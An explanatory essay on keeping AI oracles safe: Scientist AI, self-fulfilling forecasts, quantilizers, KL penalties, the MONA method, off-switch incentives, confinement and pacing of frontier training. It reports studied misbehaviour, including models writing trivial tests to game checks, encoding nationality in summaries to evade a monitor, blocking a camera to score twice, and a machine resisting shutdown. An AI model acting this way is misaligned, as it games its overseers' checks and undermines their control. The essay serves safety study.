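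Before training, an automatic process would rewrite all the source material. Direct measurements, program outputs and proved theorems would go into the data as facts. Nearly everything else would become a record of who said what and when. For example, the Flat Earth Society's website states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The data would record only that the society said so in 2025. The claim itself would be a separate statement, and the predictor would have to estimate its probability.

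Suppose a new drug has a 50 per cent chance of being safe. Its manufacturer would call it safe 95 per cent of the time if it were, and 60 per cent of the time if it weren't. Once the manufacturer has called it safe, the chance that it is safe is 0.95/(0.95 + 0.60), or 61 per cent. A model trained to continue text learns that manufacturers usually call their drugs safe, and may repeat the claim. Scientist AI should treat the manufacturer's statement as evidence and answer 61 per cent. Text by people who lie, flatter or fear death likewise becomes evidence about those people, and the predictor has no reason to imitate them.

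The target of training is the Bayesian posterior, the set of probabilities that follow from a starting distribution *P*<sub>0</sub> and a fixed body of data *D*. For a question *y* in a context *x*, the predictor's answer *Q* should approach

$$P_0(y \mid x, D)$$

and the training error is zero only if every answer matches. The posterior may be wrong if the data is poor, but it doesn't depend on what anyone would like to happen. For difficult questions, a second component proposes intermediate statements, much like the steps of a proof sketch, and the predictor estimates how likely each one is.

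Consequence-invariant training rules out reinforcement learning based on the effects of the predictor's answers. It also rules out saving several versions of the network, deploying them, and keeping the one with the most accurate forecasts, a practice many engineers would consider harmless. A version could be the most accurate because it made its own forecasts come true.

Bengio and colleagues also express the requirement as a symmetry. If two futures are equally likely under the starting distribution, swapping them must make no difference to how training proceeds. They illustrate this with a marker that moves one step left or right each turn. Any forecast between 25 and 75 per cent for a step to the right becomes accurate once the predictor announces it. A predictor could therefore guide the marker to position +5 while forecasting accurately, by announcing 75 per cent whenever the marker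 is left of +5 and 25 per cent whenever it is right of +5. A predictor with the symmetry can't do this, because it would have to pull equally hard towards −5. It could still pull the marker to 0, because swapping left and right leaves 0 unchanged.

The paper requires the training process to have this symmetry, but not every network produced during training, because a half-trained network makes lopsided errors. Engineers would find it hard to verify the symmetry from a system's behaviour. Outcomes seen after deployment may also enter the data for a later training run, so repeated retraining could still move forecasts towards a self-fulfilling value. To prevent this, the design requires the predictor to treat each published answer as an intervention in the world, so that it can identify which outcomes its earlier answers caused.

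### A guardrail for risky answers

Ordinary program code around the predictor, called the scaffold, controls which answers people see. It follows fixed rules that people can inspect. One rule is a guardrail against a harm that the designers name. The predictor estimates the probability *p* of that harm twice, once assuming the scaffold releases an answer and once assuming it withholds the answer. The scaffold withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of the harm, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by α or more.

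If α is 0.5, the scaffold withholds an answer that raises the chance of harm from 1 to 2 per cent, because the log-odds increase by 0.70. It releases an answer that raises the chance from 50 to 51 per cent, because the log-odds increase by only 0.04. The rule is therefore stricter about rare harms than about harms that are already likely. It also relies on silence being the cautious choice, and Bengio and colleagues accept that settings where silence carries its own risk need a separate analysis.

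If each of 100 answers raises the log-odds of harm by 0.1, every answer passes the guardrail, but together they could raise the chance of harm from one in a million to about 2 per cent. The paper therefore sets a separate limit for the whole period of use, and assumes that a perfectly honest predictor behind the guardrail would stay within it.

### The safety bound

The main theorem concerns predictors that are imperfect because training hasn't finished. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harm above that overall limit, compared with a system that never answers. According to the theorem, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is no greater than the product of two numbers:

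- the largest share of dangerous predictors to be found among randomly initialised networks with about the same training error
- the largest factor by which training can increase that share.

If the share is never above one in a billion and training multiplies it by at most a thousand, the probability is at most one in a million. The proof takes only a few lines because it assumes that the multiplier is finite. The argument depends on both numbers being small, and nobody can compute either directly.

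Bengio and colleagues expect the second number to be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors. They expect the first to be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, the predictor acts as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and the harm is severe illness in 100 initially healthy users. Causing it might take 100 wrong safety judgements per user, or 10,000 in all. If the errors were independent and each had a probability of 1 per cent, the probability of all 10,000 occurring would be 10<sup>−20,000</sup>.

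In practice, errors are seldom independent, as the paper acknowledges. A predictor that hasn't learned that a certain kind of flattery harms people will misjudge all 10,000 replies for the same reason. If one predictor in a hundred had that gap, the share would be 1 per cent. Hägele and colleagues' results suggest that models make consistent errors when training rewards the wrong thing, and consequence-invariant training is meant to avoid such rewards. But a gap in the training data could cause consistent errors too, even without any reward. Bengio and colleagues would reply that the honest posterior has the same gap, so the harm is a mistake and falls outside the theorem, but users would still be harmed.

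They exclude harm from honest errors caused by a lack of data or computing, misuse by people, and the safety of agents that developers build on top of the predictor. The theorem also doesn't cover attacks through specially written questions or cases where several predictors interact. The researchers propose that critics try to refute the bound by searching for dangerous networks with similar training error. Finding many would show that the first number is too large, but finding none wouldn't prove that it is small.

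With unlimited computing power, the predictor would match the posterior exactly, and the argument wouldn't need the claim that dangerous predictors are rare. More computing power makes this design safer if the posterior is sound. Christiano's argument about agents inside a universal predictor is a reason to doubt that it is. The theorem measures danger using the posterior's own probabilities, so it couldn't reveal that the posterior was wrong. Bengio and colleagues assume a neutral starting distribution and data that nobody has selected to cause harm.

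### Progress towards a working system

The July 2026 paper specifies what rewriting the data must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for doing it. This is a large gap, because almost everything depends on correctly separating facts from claims. Developers would also have to train the predictor from scratch, because an existing language model may already have absorbed human drives.

Bengio founded the organisation LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build the system, with $40 million from philanthropic backers. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and test core components at scale. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, LawZero first aims to build a guardrail that companies could attach to their existing models, and may later build an entirely new model. Be Giant's *How to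 keep AI in check?* reported in November 2026 that work on the system was still under way.

Serving as a guardrail on someone else's commercial model is a harder test for an oracle than answering questions, because that model may still pursue goals and can propose many actions until one passes. In Khattar and colleagues' robot simulations, comparing more proposals let more unsafe movements through the filter, because the filter relied on the same faulty predictions used to compare them. An independently trained predictor should make different errors, but a strong enough search could find those too. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system that also needs independent verification and controls on the whole system's operation.

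LawZero says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, because the honesty that makes the predictor useful also makes deception extremely unlikely. This is plausible for the training target, where the same posterior serves both aims. It is less convincing for the complete system, because the guardrail will sometimes withhold an answer that people need, and the predictor can't learn during training from the results of its own advice. Gwern's examples suggest that such feedback is valuable.

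### Answering with a range

Even a predictor with no goals has to choose an answer when several would come true if given. The Scientist AI scaffold chooses by a published rule, such as preferring the answer with the lowest predicted harm. The counterfactual oracle avoids the choice by forecasting what would happen if nobody read the answer. Heitzig objects that anyone who reads the forecast knows its premise is false, and if the outcome depends on what readers believe, the forecast is about a situation they aren't in. The 30 per cent error in the company experiment is an example of this problem.

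His alternative, a fixed rule for reporting a set of probabilities, works as follows. Let *f*(*C*) be the chance of the event after the oracle announces the set *C*. Readers may adopt the whole set or narrow it to any part *C*′, including the empty set, which stands for no answer at all. The set is self-consistent if it contains exactly the chances that could result:

$$C = \{\, f(C') : C' \subseteq C \,\}$$

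The oracle must report the smallest such set. Heitzig proves that one always exists and that it is a single number if the answer has no effect on the event.

In the simplest case, the oracle can answer only with intervals. Suppose people ask how likely a petrol shortage is. With no forecast, the probability is 0.3. If the oracle announces a single probability *p*, drivers react and the actual probability becomes 0.2 + 0.5*p*.

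1. The interval must contain 0.3, the chance with no answer.
2. Readers might then settle on 0.3, which would make the real chance 0.35, so the interval must contain 0.35 as well.
3. Settling on 0.35 gives 0.375, and then 0.3875, and so on towards 0.4, where the announced and real chances agree.

The oracle answers with the smallest interval that contains all these numbers, which is 0.3 to 0.4. If readers settle on any number in it, the real chance will be between 0.35 and 0.4, which is still inside the interval. A counterfactual oracle would have answered 0.3, and the real chance would have been 0.35. Heitzig proves that the interval always runs from the chance if the oracle gives no answer to the value that repeated asking would reach, provided two conditions hold. First, the real chance must vary continuously with the announced chance and never fall as the announced chance rises. Second,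 announcing a range must never provoke a reaction outside the range of reactions to its individual values.

In the petrol example, only one announcement, 0.4, would come true exactly. An oracle required to give a self-consistent number would have to give that one, so using an interval loses precision without preventing any abuse. The interval is more useful for questions like the founder's, where 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would all come true. Under the same two conditions, it runs from 0.1 to 0.4, because repeated asking starts at 0.4 and moves down. It leaves out both optimistic answers, and investors who read it may well give up on the company. Heitzig also offers a version that includes every self-fulfilling number, which gives 0.1 to 0.9. This treats the possibilities evenly but tells the founder very little.

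The designers still have to choose between these versions, but they do so in advance and in public, which is much safer than leaving the choice to the oracle. It is harder to learn how people would react. Applying the rule requires estimating what would happen after every possible answer, including ranges that nobody has ever announced, but the designers can observe only what follows the answer the oracle actually gives.

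## Limiting the search and correcting the objective

An oracle with no stake in its answers would not need a perfect objective, but nobody has built such an oracle yet. Some researchers therefore assume that the objective will be flawed and try to limit the damage. They either limit the search, so that it exploits fewer flaws, or let people revise the objective as they learn what it leaves out.

### Picking at random from the good options

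In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer, a system designed not to simply pick the best option. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the system's designers start from a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take each one. The quantilizer ranks these actions by the proxy objective and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*, for example the top 1 per cent.

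Suppose the official in the farming district asks for the largest harvest, and the base distribution consists of the plans irrigation engineers ordinarily write. One plan in 10,000 would dry up the river. An oracle that maximised the harvest would return one of those plans. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 picks at random from the top 1 per cent of plans. Even if that group contains every plan that would dry up the river, those plans make up only 1 per cent of the group.

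The general rule takes two steps, which Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out. Let *D*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* in the base distribution and *Q*(*a*) its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction and scales up the rest, so no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before:

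$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

If *h*(*a*) is the harm an action does, and is never negative, multiplying both sides by *h*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,h(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,h(a)$$

Expected harm therefore rises by a factor of at most 1/*q*. If ordinary actions cause a disaster one time in a billion, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.001 causes one at most one time in a million. Taylor also proved that quantilizing gets the highest proxy score of any strategy that keeps to this limit.

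The limit holds however wrong the proxy is and however much computing power the system has. A faster computer would let the quantilizer rank actions more accurately, but it couldn't make any action more than 1/*q* times as likely. An old objection to systems that settle for "good enough" is that they might build a maximiser, because that is a very effective way to get a good enough result. Under the same limit, a quantilizer is at most 1/*q* times as likely to build one as the people it is modelled on.

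The same inequality also limits good answers. If medical researchers would write down a particular cure once in a trillion attempts, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.001 finds it at most once in a billion. A quantilizer can improve on what people already do, but it is poorly suited to the questions that make a superintelligent oracle attractive.

### Where the guarantee weakens

The guarantee covers one decision. Over 1,000 separate decisions, a one-in-a-million risk adds up to about one in a thousand. The problem is worse if a disaster takes several steps. If it takes ten, and a person would independently take each with a probability of one in a thousand, the person would take all ten once in 10<sup>30</sup> attempts. But a quantilizer that chooses one step at a time with *q* = 0.001 is certain to take all ten if the proxy ranks each of them highest.

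Designers can avoid this by making the quantilizer choose a whole course of action at once. The chance of the ten-step disaster is then at most one in 10<sup>27</sup>, but the system can improve on ordinary behaviour by only the same factor of 1,000 over the entire job. For an oracle, designers would have to treat a series of related questions as one decision.

A bad base distribution also undermines the guarantee. If 1 per cent of ordinary plans are disastrous, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 might return only disastrous plans. Designers can't confirm a one-in-a-billion risk by checking a few thousand plans, so they would have to rely on an estimate of how rare disasters are.

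Carey adds a less obvious condition, which concerns good effects that the proxy omits. Ordinary actions may do hidden good that offsets their hidden harm, and a quantilizer might keep the harm and lose the good. If an action's hidden benefit can be as large as *c*, and the base distribution's average hidden loss is at most *k*, the guaranteed true value is the quantilizer's expected proxy score minus

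$$\frac{k}{q} + \frac{1-q}{q}\,c$$

With *q* = 0.01, each unit of possible hidden benefit lowers the guarantee by 99 units. If hidden benefits and losses are both unlimited, only imitating the base distribution offers any guarantee. Carey's essay *when to use quantilization* describes unlimited hidden benefits and losses as the more realistic assumption for a fully general, autonomous task, and leaves open whether any important task meets the stricter conditions.

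Carey also tested the method on three simulated tasks with misleading proxies. In one, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but its proxy score measured how far it leaned forward. A system trained to maximise the score leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers, which Carey trained to imitate only the highest-scoring human demonstrations, beat the maximisers on all three tasks. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 also hopped much better than a system that imitated all the demonstrations, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than that system at driving a car between two hills and at pinball. The guarantee applied only to pinball, so the theory didn't predict where the method would help.

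### KL penalties and early stopping

Developers of language models use a related restraint. They start with a model trained to predict text, train it further with rewards, and subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. If *P*<sub>0</sub> is the original distribution of answers and *P* the new one, training aims to maximise

$$\lambda\,E_P[U] - d_{KL}(P \,\|\, P_0)$$

where *U* is the proxy score and λ sets the optimisation pressure. The best solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by *e*<sup>λ*U*</sup> and rescales the results to add up to 1.

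This penalty resembles quantilizing but gives a weaker guarantee, because KL divergence is an average over answers and doesn't limit how much more likely any one answer can become. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.001 has a divergence of 6.9 nats from its base distribution, and it raises the probability of a disaster that is one in a billion under that distribution to at most one in a million. Another system with the same divergence could cause that disaster 36 per cent of the time, by moving that much probability to the disastrous answer and leaving the proportions of the others unchanged.

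Capping the proxy score limits how much more likely any answer can become. If scores can differ by at most 1 and λ is 6.9, no answer becomes more than about 1,000 times as likely, the same limit as the quantilizer's. Without a cap, one answer with an enormous score can overcome any fixed penalty, so the heavy-tailed errors that made best-of-n selection useless are a problem here too.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) object that the penalty measures distance from the original model, which isn't directly related to danger. Suppose a medical model gives a lethal dose in 1 per cent of its answers to some question. Training it to give that dose every time moves it 4.6 nats from the original. If it answers an English question in French one time in a million, training it to do so every time moves it 13.8 nats, so the penalty discourages the harmless change three times as strongly.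 Farquhar and colleagues add that developers will struggle to set the strength of the penalty if they can't tell when reward hacking is happening. They make much the same objection to quantilizers, whose designers have to choose both *q* and the base distribution.

Early stopping ends training before the system has fully learned to maximise its proxy. Marklund and colleagues suggest that a KL penalty and early stopping both work by limiting how much the system learns about its environment. Ideally, a developer would stop training when true value peaks, but they can't measure true value if they are training an oracle on questions nobody can answer.

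### The right amount of pressure

Marklund and colleagues argued that an all-knowing agent would need an impractical amount of information about what people want. Their third theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law, is more encouraging. For any limit on how much information a proxy can carry, there is some proxy within that limit, and some pressure λ above zero, for which a restrained agent does better than the contemporary value, which is the value people would have without the agent. The theorem requires only that, among the best policies chosen in ignorance, some sometimes turn out better than others.

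Weak pressure is helpful when high proxy scores go with high true value on average, even if the very highest scores don't. Suppose an agent starts by choosing evenly among 1,000 policies. Nearly half have a true value of 0.6 and a proxy score of 1, and just as many have a true value of 0.4 and a proxy score of 0. One policy in 1,000 is a disaster, with a true value of −1 and a proxy score of 3. The KL formula gives these results:

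| Pressure λ | Average proxy score | Chance of the disaster | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 1.1% | 0.53 |
| 2 | 1.07 | 8.8% | 0.44 |
| 4 | 2.71 | 85% | −0.77 |

In this example, some pressure improves the result, but a little more makes it worse than with no pressure at all. The proxy score rises with each row of the table, so a designer who could see only that column would have no reason to stop at 1.

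The theorem shows that a good combination of proxy and pressure exists, but not how to find it or how much it would gain. It also doesn't guarantee that a designer's existing proxy will work. If high scores on that proxy are associated with low true value from the start, every increase in pressure makes the result worse.

Maier and colleagues, whose paper calls for a principled limit on optimisation, also argue that training does not produce a system that satisfies its objective, contrary to common belief. The network can't represent every function, the data is only a sample, and the training algorithm stops at an approximate solution. Even a perfectly written objective would therefore produce a system with somewhat different aims, and that system might behave unpredictably in situations unlike its training.

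Stopping a search early deliberately introduces error. That is a fault if the objective is right, but it may keep the system safe if the objective is flawed. It is hard to say where to set the limit because nobody can know beforehand how much search would make the system dangerous. A cautious developer would have to set it well below the level at which anything had gone wrong, and the system would lose some useful ability as a result.

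### Approving one step at a time

Restraint can also apply to how far ahead a system plans. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end of a task strengthens the earlier steps that led to it. This is how systems learn long strategies, including ones that tamper with their own evaluation. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", to prevent that. Ordinary training maximises the sum of all future rewards, while MONA trains each step only on

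$$r_i + A_i$$

where *r<sub>i</sub>* is the immediate reward for step *i* and *A<sub>i</sub>* is an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. The overseer has to make this judgement without seeing what the step leads to. A step that prepares a trick earns nothing when the trick eventually pays off, so the system has no incentive to learn it unless the overseer also thinks the step looks useful.

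The researchers compared the two methods in three environments, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and a bad program that passed them. The model trained with MONA got a lower reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

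In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality and then decided from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The ordinary model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application listed her as Welsh, the model wrote favourably of her "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed her nationality to English and nothing else, the summary included a warning that she had very little disposable income. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality didn't affect its decisions.

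The third was a simple grid game in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in two boxes and score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports results for a small neural network from the original team's published data. The network blocked the camera in 91.5 per cent of games after ordinary training but in none after MONA training, when it completed the task as intended in 99.9 per cent of games.

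Whether the method works depends on where the approval comes from. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model went on to make. The new model learned to influence that copy through its tone, and the trick returned. In the grid game, the approval came from a perfect calculation of the intended behaviour, which no real overseer could supply. Heath replaced it with a learned model of good and bad behaviour. The best version never blocked the camera but did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the low figure may be mostly due to too little training.

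MONA doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step, such as a flattering answer that can earn approval immediately. The size of an oracle's answer therefore matters. If engineers request a complete chip design and receive it in one file, that file is a single step, and MONA offers no protection against anything hidden in it. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps no larger than people can evaluate accurately. For a chip, that might mean requesting one component at a time.

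The drawback of MONA is that the system won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognise. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would probably have rejected it. MONA can still outperform its overseer, because recognising a good step is often easier than thinking of one. In January 2025 the researchers did not recommend MONA for current systems, because they thought people could still detect and correct those systems' mistakes. Agents have since hacked an outside company while trying to pass a test, which weakens the case for waiting.

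### Leaving the objective open

All these methods keep the flawed objective but limit how hard the system pursues it. In an assistance game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues described in 2016, the designers don't give the system a fixed objective. A person and a machine receive the same score, which depends on what the person wants. Only the person knows what that is, so the machine has to learn it from what the person says and does.

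Uncertainty gives such a machine a reason to accept correction. Suppose an oracle controls the sluices in the farming district and estimates that a new irrigation plan is worth 10 to the district with probability 0.8, and −20 with probability 0.2 because people may care more about the river than it has seen. Carrying out the plan has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the oracle asks first, and the official approves only a good plan, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8. The oracle does better by asking, and it has no reason to stop the official from switching it off, because that refusal would mean the plan was bad.

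This result depends on how reliable the official is and how uncertain the machine is. If the official judges wrongly with probability *e*, asking is worth 8 − 12*e*, which beats acting alone only if *e* is below one in three. The machine has less reason to ask as it becomes more confident. If it has watched people for years and puts the chance that the plan is bad at 1 per cent, acting alone is worth 9.7 and asking is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so it should ask only if the official is wrong less than 2 per cent of the time.

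Critics, including Yudkowsky, object that the machine may become confident of the wrong thing. A learning system can choose only among the explanations its designers allowed for. If none of them includes a wish to protect fish, more data will not reveal that wish. If each decision the machine observes is twice as likely under one wrong explanation as under another, then after 20 decisions it will favour the first by about a million to one. It may also misread behaviour. A machine that assumes people always act on their preferences might conclude from a polluted river that people like pollution. When the official then tries to switch it off, the machine treats the attempt as a mistake.

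A machine that really knew what people wanted would be right to ignore a mistaken order, but people can't tell that machine from one that is confidently wrong. Designers can do better by leaving room for explanations nobody has listed, so the machine never becomes certain, and by teaching it to treat an attempt to switch it off as strong evidence that its explanation is wrong. They would again have to specify how strong that evidence should be. They could also make the off switch work regardless of what the machine believes, though a capable machine with a bad objective might then have a reason to disable it.

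Marklund and colleagues name three sources of information for a system that keeps learning what people want: people's feedback on what it does, their answers when it asks about outcomes it is unsure of, and its surroundings. When the official requests the largest harvest, an oracle could ask how much water must stay in the river, and the answer, a single number, would correct the objective. To ask this, the oracle would have to recognise that the river might matter, which is much easier for a system trained on human writing than for the planning systems early theorists had in mind.

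Continual feedback creates a further risk if the system's reward depends on future feedback, because the system can then increase its reward by changing what people want instead of satisfying it. A recommendation system that gradually made its users easier to please would appear to have learned their tastes. MONA reduces this incentive by requiring approval of each step before anyone sees the results, but this also discards some of the information that continual learning was meant to provide.

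### What confinement adds

Confinement means limiting what a system can reach, such as networks, equipment and its own hardware. It can reduce the damage a bad objective does, but it doesn't improve the objective. It makes people more likely to stop a system that tries to take over outside computers. It also gives people time to check an answer before acting on it, and lets developers study a system's mistakes where they do little harm.

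Its supporters treat it as a supplement because an oracle is useless unless somebody reads its answers, and any barrier that lets answers out can also let out bad ones. Farquhar and colleagues describe the related method of allowing a system only low-risk actions, which suits jobs such as managing a data centre's workload. They consider it much harder in open-ended settings, where there are many ways to bring about a result and designers have to block all the dangerous ones.

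Combining safeguards helps most when they fail for different reasons. If a quantilizer produces one dangerous answer in a million, and reviewers miss one dangerous answer in a hundred, the chance of a dangerous answer getting past both is one in 100 million, provided the failures are independent. They won't be independent if the proxy gives higher scores to answers that look safe to reviewers, because the highly ranked dangerous answers will then be the ones reviewers are most likely to miss.

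### Slowing or capping frontier training

Governments and companies could also restrain the search by limiting how quickly developers train more powerful systems. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing the frontier" as moderating when a country, or the world, develops AI above a specified level of ability. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing.

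In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed legislation that includes risk assessments, outside testing and a "speed limit" that would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. In a passage of the essay quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei also says Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. No incident had prompted the decision.

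In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is low because the company's research continues during the delay. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, since a company can lose much of its lead to a delay that barely changes when dangerous systems arrive.

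Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a cap on the share of computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. Companies would report how they use their computers, independent auditors would check the reports, and the remaining capacity would go to customers and safety research. The AI Futures Project, where Lifland, Larsen and Dean work, has published these estimates:

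| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Postponing one training run by six weeks | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| A 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research |
| A 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months for full automation of AI research |
| A 15 per cent cap on capabilities research from January 2027 | About a year for the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI |

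The estimates assume that companies keep to the waiting periods throughout, and Lifland stresses how uncertain the estimates are. The group thinks even a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover. Lifland would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown, because he expects making the risk very small to take many years, far longer than America's lead over China.

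Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks it would be a blunder to halt progress and resume later from a worse position, but is more open to pacing and complains that nobody has said how it would work. IFP, an American think tank, would shift resources away from automated AI research only if that research passed specified danger thresholds, since slowing down could delay cures and economic growth.

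Waiting for a threshold also has critics. Under one popular proposal, a company must stop development if outside auditors reject its safety case, the argument that a model is safe. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake at the edge. Nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so Westover expects commercial pressure to decide the doubtful cases.

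Slowing down may also matter less than how companies use their computing power. In the economic model in Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), moving computing power from customers to safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the starting risk is lower. Cutting capabilities research as well lowers the risk by at most a further percentage point. These results depend on how quickly safety research reduces risk, which Gan has to assume.

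Limits on training also miss the optimisation pressure that comes from searching through possible answers. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) criticises laws that identify risky models by the computing power used to train them, such as the European Union's with its threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, for assuming that larger training runs are the main source of progress. An oracle trained below the threshold could still compare a million answers to every question.
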